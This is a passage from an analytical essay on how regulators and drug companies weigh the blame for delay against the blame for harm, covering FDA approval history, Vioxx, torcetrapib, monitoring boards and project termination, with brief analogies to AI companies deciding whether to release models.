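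Kelsey's success was visible only because Germany had sold the drug and the United States had not. If both countries had waited, she would have been the official who kept a sleeping pill from the public for eighteen months over weak paperwork. Even with the comparison available, H. Weicker, who was investigating the German deformities, misread it. Kelsey recalled that he wrote to American medical centres and heard of similar cases only from Cincinnati, Merrell's home city. He thought thalidomide was on general sale in America, so he reasoned that it couldn't be the cause.

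Kelsey had not foreseen missing limbs either, and said she was very surprised by the news from Germany. She had objected that nobody had shown the drug to be safe. That objection would have been just as sound if thalidomide had turned out to be harmless, but she would not have received a presidential award for it. An AI company that holds back a model could be vindicated in the same way only if a rival released a comparable model and people could trace the harm to it.

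### Delays that nobody investigated

In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner from 1973 to 1976, said that he could not find one occasion on which a congressional committee had investigated the FDA for failing to approve a drug, and that the hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. The FDA's short biography, *Alexander Schmidt*, confirms that Congress held frequent hearings into the agency's operations during his term.

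Schmidt had an interest in saying this, since he was the one who had to testify. According to another FDA oral history, several of the agency's reviewers complained at a hearing in August 1974 of pressure to approve drugs they considered unproven or even unsafe. One of them was John Nestor, who had helped Kelsey gather evidence on thalidomide. The hearing fits Schmidt's account of what interests Congress, but it also suggests that some reviewers felt pushed towards approval.

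By then economists had begun to estimate the harm done by this caution. In a 1973 paper, Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago used data from before the 1962 law to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without it, then compared the prediction with what happened. Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act (S.2755)* reports that his book, published a year later, found that the law cut the annual flow of new drugs by about 60% and delayed marketing by two years or more. Others compared the United States with Britain, where many drugs arrived sooner, and called the difference the "drug lag". The pharmacologist Louis Lasagna and a colleague wrote a book about it in the 1970s, with a chapter on its effects on patients.

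Peltzman's estimate depends on his prediction being right. Drug companies may have been running out of easy discoveries in the 1960s, and thalidomide would have made doctors and manufacturers more cautious under any law. Some of the missing drugs were presumably useless, and the law aimed to exclude those, although Peltzman thought the market had already been removing most of them.

Beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, show how withholding a drug can both harm and protect patients. British doctors could prescribe propranolol for angina from the mid-1960s, but the FDA did not approve that use until 1973. Some Americans who would have done better in Britain must have suffered or died in the meantime. Britain also had practolol, a related drug that damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings so badly that its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s. The FDA had largely spared Americans that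 drug. Nobody can identify the individual Americans who were harmed by the wait for propranolol or those who were protected from practolol.

FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay from a free-market foundation, says that the victims of delay lie in "an invisible graveyard", while newspapers write about the victims of bad approvals and blame the FDA for their deaths. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, similarly argue that the FDA gives far too much weight to errors of commission compared with errors of omission, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. The regulator in the threshold model is in the same position.

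### AIDS activists and the price of delay

Regulators faced more blame for delay in the 1980s, as its victims became more visible. People with AIDS knew that they were ill, often knew which drugs were in trials, and expected to die before the trials finished. Many of them lived in a few large cities and had friends who could organise. In October 1988 members of ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Some carried cardboard tombstones inscribed with messages blaming the agency for their deaths.

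Later that month the FDA issued rules that let it approve drugs for life-threatening illnesses after fewer stages of testing. In 1992 it added accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as an immune cell count that should predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. The company has to confirm the benefit in later trials.

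The protesters were only part of the reason the FDA sped up approvals. It had already approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, after a quick review in 1987. Drug companies and an administration that disliked regulation also wanted faster approvals. Activists didn't always ask for speed, either. In 1994 some who had worked for early access urged the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, a new kind of HIV drug, because they feared that doctors would never learn how well it worked. They would be taking the drug themselves, so they had reason to care about both approving it too soon and approving it too late.

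The political scientist Daniel Carpenter's *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) models the agency as weighing what it could still learn about a drug against the political cost of making people wait. In his data, the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease got more press coverage and had a wealthy patient organisation. We would expect this if officials felt the cost of delay only when someone complained about it. But the evidence is observational. Journalists and donors may be drawn to diseases for which a promising treatment is close, and the FDA might approve such a treatment quickly anyway.

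If Carpenter is right, publicity corrects the bias towards delay only for some patients. Those with an obscure disease and no organised group to campaign for them are still as vulnerable to delay as angina patients were in 1970.

### An error rate for each disease

None of this settles whether the FDA is too cautious overall. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, tried to answer that question by calculating which false-positive rate would do the least expected harm for each disease. The false-positive rate is the chance that an ineffective drug passes a trial, and by convention it is set at no more than 2.5%. A lower rate keeps out more ineffective drugs but, for a trial of a given size, also rejects more effective ones.

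The working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. It assumes a 50% chance that the drug works and a trial that gives it to *n* patients and a placebo or existing treatment to another *n*. Let *N* be the number of people with the disease, α the chance of approving an ineffective drug and β the chance of rejecting an effective one. Each person who takes an ineffective drug with side effects suffers a harm *c*₁, and each person who goes without an effective drug suffers a harm *c*₂. The expected cost is then

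½ × (α*Nc*₁ + *nc*₁) + ½ × (β*Nc*₂ + γ*nNc*₂)

The term *nc*₁ is the harm to trial patients who receive a useless drug. The last term is the harm from waiting for the trial to finish, since a larger trial delays a good drug for everybody. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004, so the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each group counts as 4% of the harm of rejecting an effective drug.

They estimated *c*₂ from American health data for 2010. They added the deaths from a disease to the years that patients lived with disability, weighted by severity, and divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. This gave 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They estimated the harm from side effects, *c*₁, at 0.07 and used that figure for every drug. Denying an effective drug to someone with pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad as giving them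 a useless one, whereas for prostate cancer it is slightly less bad. A computer can then find the trial size and false-positive rate that minimize the expected harm.

| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
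| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The published version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. In the working paper, the best rate was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and below it for the other five. All 25 were leading causes of early death, so the list leaves out most of the milder conditions for which the standard test would look too lenient.

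The HIV figure is close to the conventional one because good treatments existed by 2010, which the severity measure takes into account. In 1988 the disease killed most of the people who had it, and the same method would have justified a much higher error rate. That supports the activists' case for their own disease at that time, but not the same rule for HIV drugs now.

The results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best false-positive rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, so more than half of useless drugs would pass. A single figure for side effects also can't represent a drug like thalidomide, whose harm was far worse than average and fell on people whom the trials had not studied. And a lower standard might encourage companies to submit weaker drugs, which would reduce the 50% starting chance that a drug works.

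The calculation is ambiguous evidence about blame. Officials who feared blame for bad approvals would presumably set too strict a standard for every disease, yet 2.5% is too strict for some and too lenient for others. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the conventional error rates to quality control in manufacturing, and the FDA's faster programmes do not officially change those rates for severe diseases. Habit could explain this as well as fear does, although fear may help to explain why nobody has changed the habit. *A Deadly Caution* cites the working paper while calling the FDA "far too conservative", which is fair for pancreatic cancer, but the standard for diabetes is too lenient.

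### Caution as protection for trust

The calculation treats each drug separately, but Carpenter's history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), gives a reason to consider them together. Doctors prescribe new drugs they have never tested, and patients take them, largely because they trust the FDA to have checked them. The agency's authority over large companies also depends on its reputation with doctors, courts and Congress. A disastrous approval damages that reputation and makes the agency's other approvals less valuable. Some caution that looks like officials protecting themselves may therefore also protect patients.

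In the threshold model's invented example, with a harm of 100 and a loss from waiting of 5, release was the right choice if the chance of harm was below 5%. If a bad approval also made people lose trust and avoid other drugs that would have helped them, and this added another 100 in harm, the correct threshold would be 2.5%. Anyone who counted only the effects of that one drug would think a regulator using the 2.5% threshold was twice as cautious as necessary.

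Approvals are also hard to undo. Kelsey explained that the FDA wanted to settle every known problem before approving a drug because withdrawing an approval was so tedious. Waiting keeps both approval and rejection possible, which has some value while evidence is still coming in.

But nobody has measured the loss of trust well enough to say whether it justifies the delays that occurred, and an agency will always find it convenient to believe that protecting its own reputation serves the public. Delay can also reduce trust, and the protesters who carried tombstones in Rockville did not see the FDA as their protector. An AI company could likewise argue that holding back a model protects public trust, since a disaster might turn people against the whole industry. However, the company would bear only part of that loss, while a regulator with a monopoly on approval bears nearly all the damage to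 its own reputation.

### What deadlines did to the reviewers

In 1992 Congress gave the FDA a direct reason to care about delay. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay fees that fund reviewers, and the agency commits to deciding on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs and ten months, originally twelve, for others. Missing the targets put tens of millions of dollars at risk. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

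Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied how the deadlines changed the reviews and found that reviewers were finishing just in time to meet them. For priority drugs still awaiting a decision, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month, after the deadline had passed, the likelihood had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the law.

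In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn asked whether drugs approved in the rush before a deadline were less safe. They compared these drugs with others approved from 1993 to 2005, counting how many later needed a severe safety warning on the label or left the market for safety reasons. FDA staff found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter admitted to some of them while pointing out errors in the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected result. Of 88 drugs approved near the deadline, 15% had such problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The corrected percentages represent roughly 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few would change the ratio considerably.

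The 2011 paper extended the data to 2007 and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The odds of a new severe warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline. For withdrawals over safety, of which Merck's painkiller Vioxx is the best-known example, they were 6.92 times as high. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The corrected 2008 rates correspond to an odds ratio of about 3.4.)

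Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they might pile up near any deadline and cause more problems after approval even if nobody hurried. Carpenter and colleagues tested this by comparing the drugs with ones approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and the difference remained. They also found signs that the final discussions, about labels and managing known risks, suffered most. Cohen, Gurun and Li found more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths from drugs approved just before informal calendar deadlines, when officials seem to hurry to finish pending work. The difficulty of the drugs is less likely to explain that pattern.

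Carpenter and colleagues describe an incentive that would also apply to a company. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the loss of funding follows quickly and with near certainty. The damage from a poor decision is uncertain and hard to measure, and it may take years to emerge. They acknowledge that their results do not show the deadlines did more harm than good, because quicker approval of effective drugs may have helped more people than the hurried decisions hurt. But the same agency, under the same safety laws, became readier to take risks once delay threatened its funding, and the psychology of its regulators can't have changed much between 1991 and 1993.

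### Elevidys

In 2025 an official lost his job, at least for a while, in a dispute that followed his attempt to stop Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. This inherited disease destroys boys' muscles and eventually kills them. Sarepta Therapeutics, which makes the drug, won approval in 2023 on a surrogate endpoint. Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled his own reviewers to approve it, and in 2024 he extended the approval to older patients who could no longer walk.

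By July 2025 two of those patients had died of acute liver failure, and so had a man in a trial of a related Sarepta treatment for another disease. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Vinay Prasad, a longtime critic of drug approvals based on weak evidence, had by then taken Marks's old post. Sarepta at first refused to stop supplying boys who could still walk, because none of the deaths were among them, but agreed a few days later.

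Families protested that their sons were losing muscle they would never get back. Conservative commentators and opinion writers at the *Wall Street Journal* attacked Prasad, and the activist Laura Loomer publicised his past left-leaning remarks. On 28 July the FDA said shipments could resume for boys who could walk, after concluding that a boy's death in Brazil was unrelated to the drug. Prasad left the next day and returned to the post less than two weeks later.

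The episode is almost the reverse of what Schmidt described. Prasad, who asked for the pause, was out within days, while Marks, who had approved the drug against advice, had lost his position that March in a dispute about vaccines. But the episode is weak evidence of how much the pause contributed to Prasad's departure, since Loomer's campaign was about his politics and might have succeeded without Elevidys. His quick return also suggests that he had strong supporters in the administration. Unusually, both errors had visible victims at the same time, because the patients who died and the boys waiting for treatment could all be identified.

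In November 2025 the FDA took a medical position between the two, adding its most serious type of warning to the Elevidys label and restricting the drug to patients who can walk. That decision supports the pause for patients who can't walk and makes the brief halt for everyone else look like a needless delay, though officials could not be sure of that on 18 July.

The pressure continued after Prasad left for good in 2026. In March, *Vinay Prasad Loves President Trump* (Howard, 2026) judged that he had failed when given a chance to prove himself in the real world. Prasad gave his side in an August interview with Reason, *Vinay Prasad* (2026), and said that working for the government had made him more libertarian. Meanwhile, the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board accused the FDA of blocking treatments for late-stage melanoma and Duchenne, as Raw Story's *'Kill shots'* (2026) recounts.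 *The FDA keeps breaking its word to dying patients* (Cover, 2026) made the same complaint about rare diseases in general. Sarepta faced falling Elevidys sales and new competition, and *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) reported in July that it had hired a new chief executive.

In October the FDA announced a new plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs. An analyst quoted in *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) thought it might spare investors some of the "guessing game" over approvals. Older complaints about the drug lag were mostly about patients and hardly mentioned investors, who notice a delay at once.

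On 1 December 2026 Sara Brenner became the FDA's acting commissioner for a second time. Some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). Carpenter's defence of caution assumes that officials will still be at the agency when a bad approval comes to light. Kelsey, for example, stayed for 45 years. A temporary leader has less reason to worry about the agency's reputation in ten years' time than about press criticism next week.

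## Drug companies: Merck's Vioxx and Pfizer's torcetrapib

A company loses sales when a regulator turns down its good drug, but the regulator doesn't. In the 2000s, two American companies each had to decide whether to give up a heavily promoted medicine that seemed to be harming people's hearts. Merck kept selling its painkiller Vioxx for more than four years after the first strong warning. Pfizer dropped torcetrapib, an experimental cholesterol drug, about a day after learning that more patients were dying with it than without it.

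### Vioxx, from VIGOR to withdrawal

The FDA approved Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can make the stomach bleed, and Merck wanted to show that Vioxx was gentler. Its VIGOR trial randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to a high dose of Vioxx. Patients on Vioxx had fewer than half as many serious stomach and bowel complications. But they had 20 heart attacks, compared with four among patients on naproxen.

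VIGOR had no placebo group, so either Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation, which wasn't absurd, because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does. But to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks. The gap was based on only 24 events, so chance could have exaggerated it, and the true ratio might have been as low as 1.7 to one. Even then, naproxen would have had to prevent 40%. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) pooled the observational studies of naproxen and estimated that it prevented about 14%, and probably no more than 25%.

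The report on Vioxx published in November 2000 counted 17 heart attacks instead of 20, so doctors who read it got a slightly more favorable picture of the drug than Merck had. In *Expression of Concern* (2005), Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote that at least two of the report's authors had known about the other three heart attacks months before publication. All three were in patients who did not already need aspirin for their hearts, so leaving them out also made the extra risk look confined to patients who did.

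Merck sent the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000, but the drug's label carried no warning about them until April 2002. In the meantime, Merck marketed the drug aggressively, according to Berman (2021) in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*. The cardiologist Eric Topol (2004) writes in *Failing the Public Health* that Merck also sponsored countless educational meetings where doctors heard that naproxen protected the heart and Vioxx did not harm it. Annual sales of Vioxx passed $2.5 billion.

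Merck hoped that Vioxx would also prevent colon polyps, and in a trial called APPROVe it gave 2,586 people either Vioxx or a placebo for up to three years. Forty-five patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 25 on placebo, although the trial had excluded people with heart disease. Nobody could attribute the difference to naproxen this time, because the comparison group took a placebo. The trial's monitoring board recommended stopping it, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004 (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*). By then doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million patients, according to Kravitz (2006, *Author's Reply*).

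Merck denies any wrongdoing. Michael Heinley (2006), in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, wrote for the company that Vioxx had helped many patients for whom no other medicine worked. Its main defence is that the early evidence was ambiguous. A response to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, a critical article in the *British Medical Journal*, pointed out that Merck had applied for approval with about 60 randomised trials, covering some 10,000 patients, which had found no significant excess of heart attacks or strokes. Most compared Vioxx with a placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. VIGOR's alarming result therefore followed many reassuring ones, and the studies of naproxen had conflicting results.

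But those 60 trials averaged fewer than 170 patients each, too few to detect even a doubling of something as uncommon as a heart attack. Jüni and colleagues combined the randomised trials available by the end of 2000 and found that patients on Vioxx had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as those on other treatments, with a range of 1.2 to 4.3. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. They published this after the withdrawal, so outcome bias may have made the earlier evidence look clearer than it was.

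The ambiguous evidence was a good reason to run a trial designed to measure heart risk, but Merck completed none before 2004. The company had little commercial reason to hurry, because it was already persuading many doctors that Vioxx was safe, and a trial that confirmed the danger would have ended billions of dollars in sales.

### The harm and who paid for it

*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005) estimates that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham was a scientist at the FDA. The estimate assumes that the drug doubled heart attack risk at the standard dose, as in APPROVe, and multiplied it by five at the high dose, as in VIGOR. Without Vioxx, between 7.9 and 12.4 of every 1,000 patients would have had a heart attack each year. American pharmacies dispensed 106.7 million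 prescriptions, 17.6% of them for the high dose. If the average prescription lasted about 25 days, these figures reproduce the published range.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed risks. Graham and colleagues' own study of patients in California found smaller increases in risk, of 23% at the standard dose and threefold at the high dose, compared with people who had stopped taking such painkillers. Using those figures in the same calculation gives roughly 31,000 to 49,000 cases. Some cases also happened before VIGOR, so the delay didn't cause all of them. The harm was still very large, and Graham and colleagues thought many of the cases were fatal.

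Few of the people Vioxx harmed could prove it, because heart attacks are common in older people with arthritis and a patient who had one while taking the drug might have had it anyway. Merck fought the lawsuits one at a time and won most of those that reached a verdict. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion, about two years of Vioxx sales at their peak, to settle most of the American claims without admitting fault. Shareholders lost money sooner, when Merck's share price fell by more than a quarter on the day it withdrew the drug.

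The executives lost much less. Raymond Gilmartin, the chief executive, stepped down in May 2005, less than a year before he was due to retire. Edward Scolnick, who led research when the VIGOR results came in, left that post before the withdrawal. The company later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, but prosecutors charged no executives. In the threshold model, the executives' chance of personal blame was low and their loss was limited, although the company eventually paid a great deal. An executive in 2000 could not have known the outcome, but could reasonably have expected any consequences to come slowly.

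### Monitoring boards and stopping rules

Someone has to check during a drug trial whether the drug is harming patients. If the company or the trial's doctors could see the results as they came in, they might treat patients differently or alter the trial to get a more favorable result. Companies therefore appoint a *data and safety monitoring board*, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who are not supposed to work for the company or own its shares. Members can discuss the trial's progress with the company in an open session, but they review deaths and illnesses in each treatment group in private. They then recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial, and the company makes the final decision.

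A *stopping rule* is a condition, fixed in advance, under which a trial must stop. In drug trials it is usually a boundary for a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug had no effect. The boundary has to be strict because the board checks the data many times. If a board stopped a trial whenever the p-value fell below 0.05, it would raise a false alarm about a harmless drug 5% of the time with one check, about 14% with five and about 19% with ten.

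Boards treat these rules as guidelines. A board may stop earlier if several kinds of harm appear together, because patients could die while it waits for one measure to reach its threshold. Stopping too soon also has drawbacks. Nissen criticised the early end of ADAPT, a trial of two painkillers for preventing Alzheimer's disease, which closed in December 2004 amid the alarm over Vioxx and similar drugs. He argued that nobody could interpret the trial's heart data reliably because it had closed early without following proper procedures.

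### Torcetrapib's last weekend

Torcetrapib raises HDL, so-called good cholesterol. Pfizer hoped to sell it in combination with Lipitor, the world's best-selling drug, whose patent was due to expire within a few years. A trial called ILLUMINATE compared the combination with Lipitor alone in 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. Pfizer planned to follow them for an average of four and a half years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010).

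The one warning sign had come in October 2006, when Pfizer released results showing that torcetrapib slightly raised blood pressure, which is worrying in a heart drug. Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) reports that the company called the data a "very early snapshot" and carried on. The monitoring board completed a full review late that month and let the trial continue. On Thursday 30 November, Pfizer's new chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib could be one of the most important developments in heart disease for decades.

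The next day the board looked again and found 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among those taking only Lipitor. It telephoned Pfizer that evening. Berenson (2006), in *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer*, reports that the company's chief scientist, John LaMattina, got the news at 7 a.m. on Saturday, and that senior executives were on a conference call by 8 a.m. and decided to stop the trial less than three hours later. By that night Pfizer had told more than 100 investigators to take their patients off the drug and had announced the end of the whole programme. The company had reportedly spent $800 million, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Pfizer Ends Clinical Trials for the CETP,Torcetrapib (Illuminate) Due to Safety Concerns* (2006), while Berenson puts the loss at nearly $1 billion.

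The board's boundary was a p-value of 0.01 for the difference in deaths. By a rough calculation, the result only just crossed it. If torcetrapib had made no difference, each of the 133 deaths would have been equally likely to happen in either group, and a split at least as uneven as the actual 82 to 51 would occur about 0.9% of the time. With one death fewer in the torcetrapib group and one more in the other, that figure would have been about 1.5%, and the result would not have crossed the boundary, although the board also saw more heart failure and other problems in the torcetrapib group.

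### How much blame the board absorbed

The board and its rule left Pfizer's executives with little to decide. The boundary was set before the deaths occurred, and nobody at the company could see the results by treatment group, so critics couldn't accuse Kindler of hiding deaths or losing his nerve. In the threshold model, the board's recommendation made it almost certain that later deaths would be attributed to anyone who overrode it. It also made stopping less damaging to the executives personally, because investors could see the reason. Leaders in Bhaskar and Thomas's model give up evidence when they cancel a project, but ILLUMINATE's comparison group supplied that evidence.

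Officials and scientists treated the decision as a misfortune. The FDA said it fully supported the decision. Philip Barter, who chaired the trial's steering committee, said in Pfizer's (2006) announcement that the news was "totally unexpected and disappointing". Investors were less forgiving, and Pfizer's shares fell by about a tenth on the Monday. The company sped up cost cuts it had already planned, but Kindler remained chief executive for another four years. A monitoring board can make it clear that the person who stopped a drug had a good reason, even though the company still loses the drug's value.

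The comparison with Merck has serious limits. Torcetrapib was unlicensed and earned nothing, while Vioxx was earning billions. The evidence against torcetrapib was a count of deaths in a trial, whereas the early evidence on Vioxx was a few heart attacks with two possible explanations. Pfizer also had little to gain by continuing, since the FDA would not have approved a heart drug that killed patients. Pfizer did not expect lawsuits like Merck's, because its patients had signed forms accepting the risks of a trial. Withdrawing Vioxx exposed Merck to claims from everyone who had had a heart attack while taking it.

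Merck also acted quickly once a monitoring board gave it a clear result, withdrawing Vioxx the same month. The companies' behaviour differed mainly in the years before that. VIGOR had a monitoring board made up of rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, whose expertise suited a trial about arthritis and stomachs but not the interpretation of heart attacks. Another trial, of Vioxx for people with memory problems, had no board, so Merck was judging its own product. In July 2001 Merck told the FDA of 29 deaths among 1,067 patients taking the drug in its dementia research and 17 among 1,075 taking a placebo.

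Pfizer's painkiller Celebrex, which works in a similar way to Vioxx, is a fairer comparison. In December 2004 Pfizer announced the end of a trial in which patients on Celebrex had 2.5 times as many heart attacks and strokes at one dose and 3.4 times as many at a higher one. Although Pfizer abandoned torcetrapib overnight, it kept selling Celebrex, a profitable drug, with a stronger warning. That may have been the right decision, since a trial of about 24,000 patients later found that moderate doses of Celebrex were no more dangerous to the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen.

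An AI company could copy parts of this arrangement by letting outsiders see the safety results first and agreeing on a limit before anyone knows them. It would struggle to copy the comparison group, because a company can rarely observe what would have happened without its model. An outside panel would therefore often have to base its recommendation on evidence more like VIGOR's than ILLUMINATE's.

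### Weak projects that hurt nobody

Most failing drugs never produce a death count but don't work very well, and the company has to decide whether to keep spending money on them. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied this decision for 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Companies test a drug first for safety in a few patients (Phase I), then for signs of benefit in a larger group (Phase II), and finally in a large and expensive comparison (Phase III).

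In their model, a Phase II trial costs *I* and succeeds with probability *p*, in which case the drug is worth *X*. If the company could recover *A* by giving up, it should continue only if *pX* − *I* is at least *A*. But a manager whose job depends on the drug also gets a private benefit *b* from continuing, and so continues if *pX* − *I* + *b* is at least *A*. Suppose the trial costs $24 million, success is worth $200 million and the company could sell the drug now for $6 million. The company should continue if the chance of success is at least 15%. A manager who values keeping the project at $10 million will continue if the chance is at least 10%.

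Managers at a company with only one or two drugs should have a large *b*, because ending a project may mean closing the company. Managers at a large company can move on to another drug. Guedj and Scharfstein compared established companies with early-stage ones, defined as those with annual revenue of at most $30 million. Early-stage companies took 61.4% of their drugs into Phase II within two years, compared with 45.3% at established companies. The early-stage companies' drugs then did worse, shrinking tumours in about 6% of patients instead of 12%. Early-stage companies with plenty of cash accounted for most of the difference.

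| | Established companies | Early-stage, little cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entered Phase II within two years** | 63 of 139 (45%) | 28 of 55 (51%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| **Of those, entered Phase III within three years** | 22 of 63 (35%) | 7 of 28 (25%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |

Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that early-stage companies were gambling on long shots because success would pay more, which could have been reasonable. Their drugs were about as novel as the others, and the few that reached the market sold less. Partnerships with large drug companies didn't make early-stage companies more selective. The cash figures suggest that investors impose some discipline, since a company that has to raise money for its next trial must persuade outsiders that the drug is worth testing.

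The results don't show why managers continued. Guedj and Scharfstein acknowledge that *b* could represent overoptimism as well as fear of losing a job. Companies also choose which drugs to test, and *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 projects, emphasises that this choice depends on expected profits as well as scientific promise. But if the explanation is right, an AI company that depends on a single line of models should find it harder to cancel a model than a company with other products, such as Google, would.

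### Making it easier to stop

Large companies also struggle to stop failing projects. In *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015) argue that the main obstacles are behaviour, culture and organisation. Dennis Lendrem gave an example in The Medicine Maker's *Accepting R&D Failure*. In 1990 his company met to decide whether to ask for permission to begin human trials of a drug with poor data. Some colleagues opposed another toxicity study because it would cause a delay and might produce more bad news. The company also had a quota of applications to meet that year.

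Lendrem calls this progression-seeking, rather than truth-seeking. He thinks the industry made it worse after 1990 by trying to develop drugs faster. Companies ran tasks in parallel, which got successful drugs to market sooner but meant they had spent more on each failed drug by the time they learned it didn't work. Peck and colleagues recommend rewarding good decisions instead of good outcomes, which is process accountability applied to drug research. They would count a justified cancellation as a success and drop targets for the number of projects that advance. They also want companies to calculate what else the money could have paid for, so that ending a project looks like a gain.

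*First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, published in 2026, reports that companies still reward project leaders for moving drugs forward quickly. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, another 2026 paper, blames decades of failed Alzheimer's drugs partly on decision-makers who had every incentive to proceed and "very little protection if they chose to stop". The repeated failures could also reflect how poorly scientists understand the disease.

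There is some evidence that stopping early helps companies succeed. Disruptor League's *The Terminator Effect* (2014) describes a Boston Consulting Group study of about 840 drug candidates, which found that the strongest predictor of success was a company's habit of ending many projects before Phase II. However, companies with better scientists or more candidates to choose from might show the same pattern. Companies can also stop too soon. A Chinese commentary on Peck and colleagues' article, *终止新药研发项目为何如此困难?* (reposted by ipsvirus, 2015), points out that the first statin failed in its first animal model and that Prozac failed its first Phase II trial. A strict policy of ending weak projects could have eliminated both drugs, and nobody would have known what patients had lost.

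For years, AstraZeneca encouraged its scientists to produce large numbers of drug candidates. In 2011 it began asking five questions about each project: whether it had the right biological target, whether enough of the drug reached the right tissue, whether the drug was acceptably safe, whether it was aimed at the right patients, and whether the market was worthwhile. Managers also encouraged staff to look for reasons to stop projects. The company reported in 2018 that the share of candidates successfully completing Phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

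The new approach may not explain all of that improvement. AstraZeneca started below the industry average, so some recovery was likely anyway. Failure rates were also falling elsewhere. *The endless frontier?*, an analysis of more than 50,000 projects from 1990 to 2017, found lower failure rates at every stage of clinical research in recent years and quicker decisions to discontinue projects.

Eli Lilly went further by separating the people who test a drug from those who would benefit if its development continued. Its Chorus unit, set up in the early 2000s, has a small staff who hire outside contractors to find out quickly and cheaply whether a drug has a useful effect in patients. If it does, another part of Lilly runs the later trials. If not, Chorus moves on to the next drug. Ending a project therefore doesn't end anyone's job, which should make *b* much smaller. In 2015 members of the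 unit reported large savings in time and money compared with conventional development over its first decade, but they were describing their own work, and Lilly had not assigned drugs to Chorus at random.

Investors can still undermine such reforms if they judge a company by how many drugs it has in trials. Peck and colleagues therefore advise companies to explain the policy to shareholders and the financial markets, including how long it will take to produce results.

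## The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger

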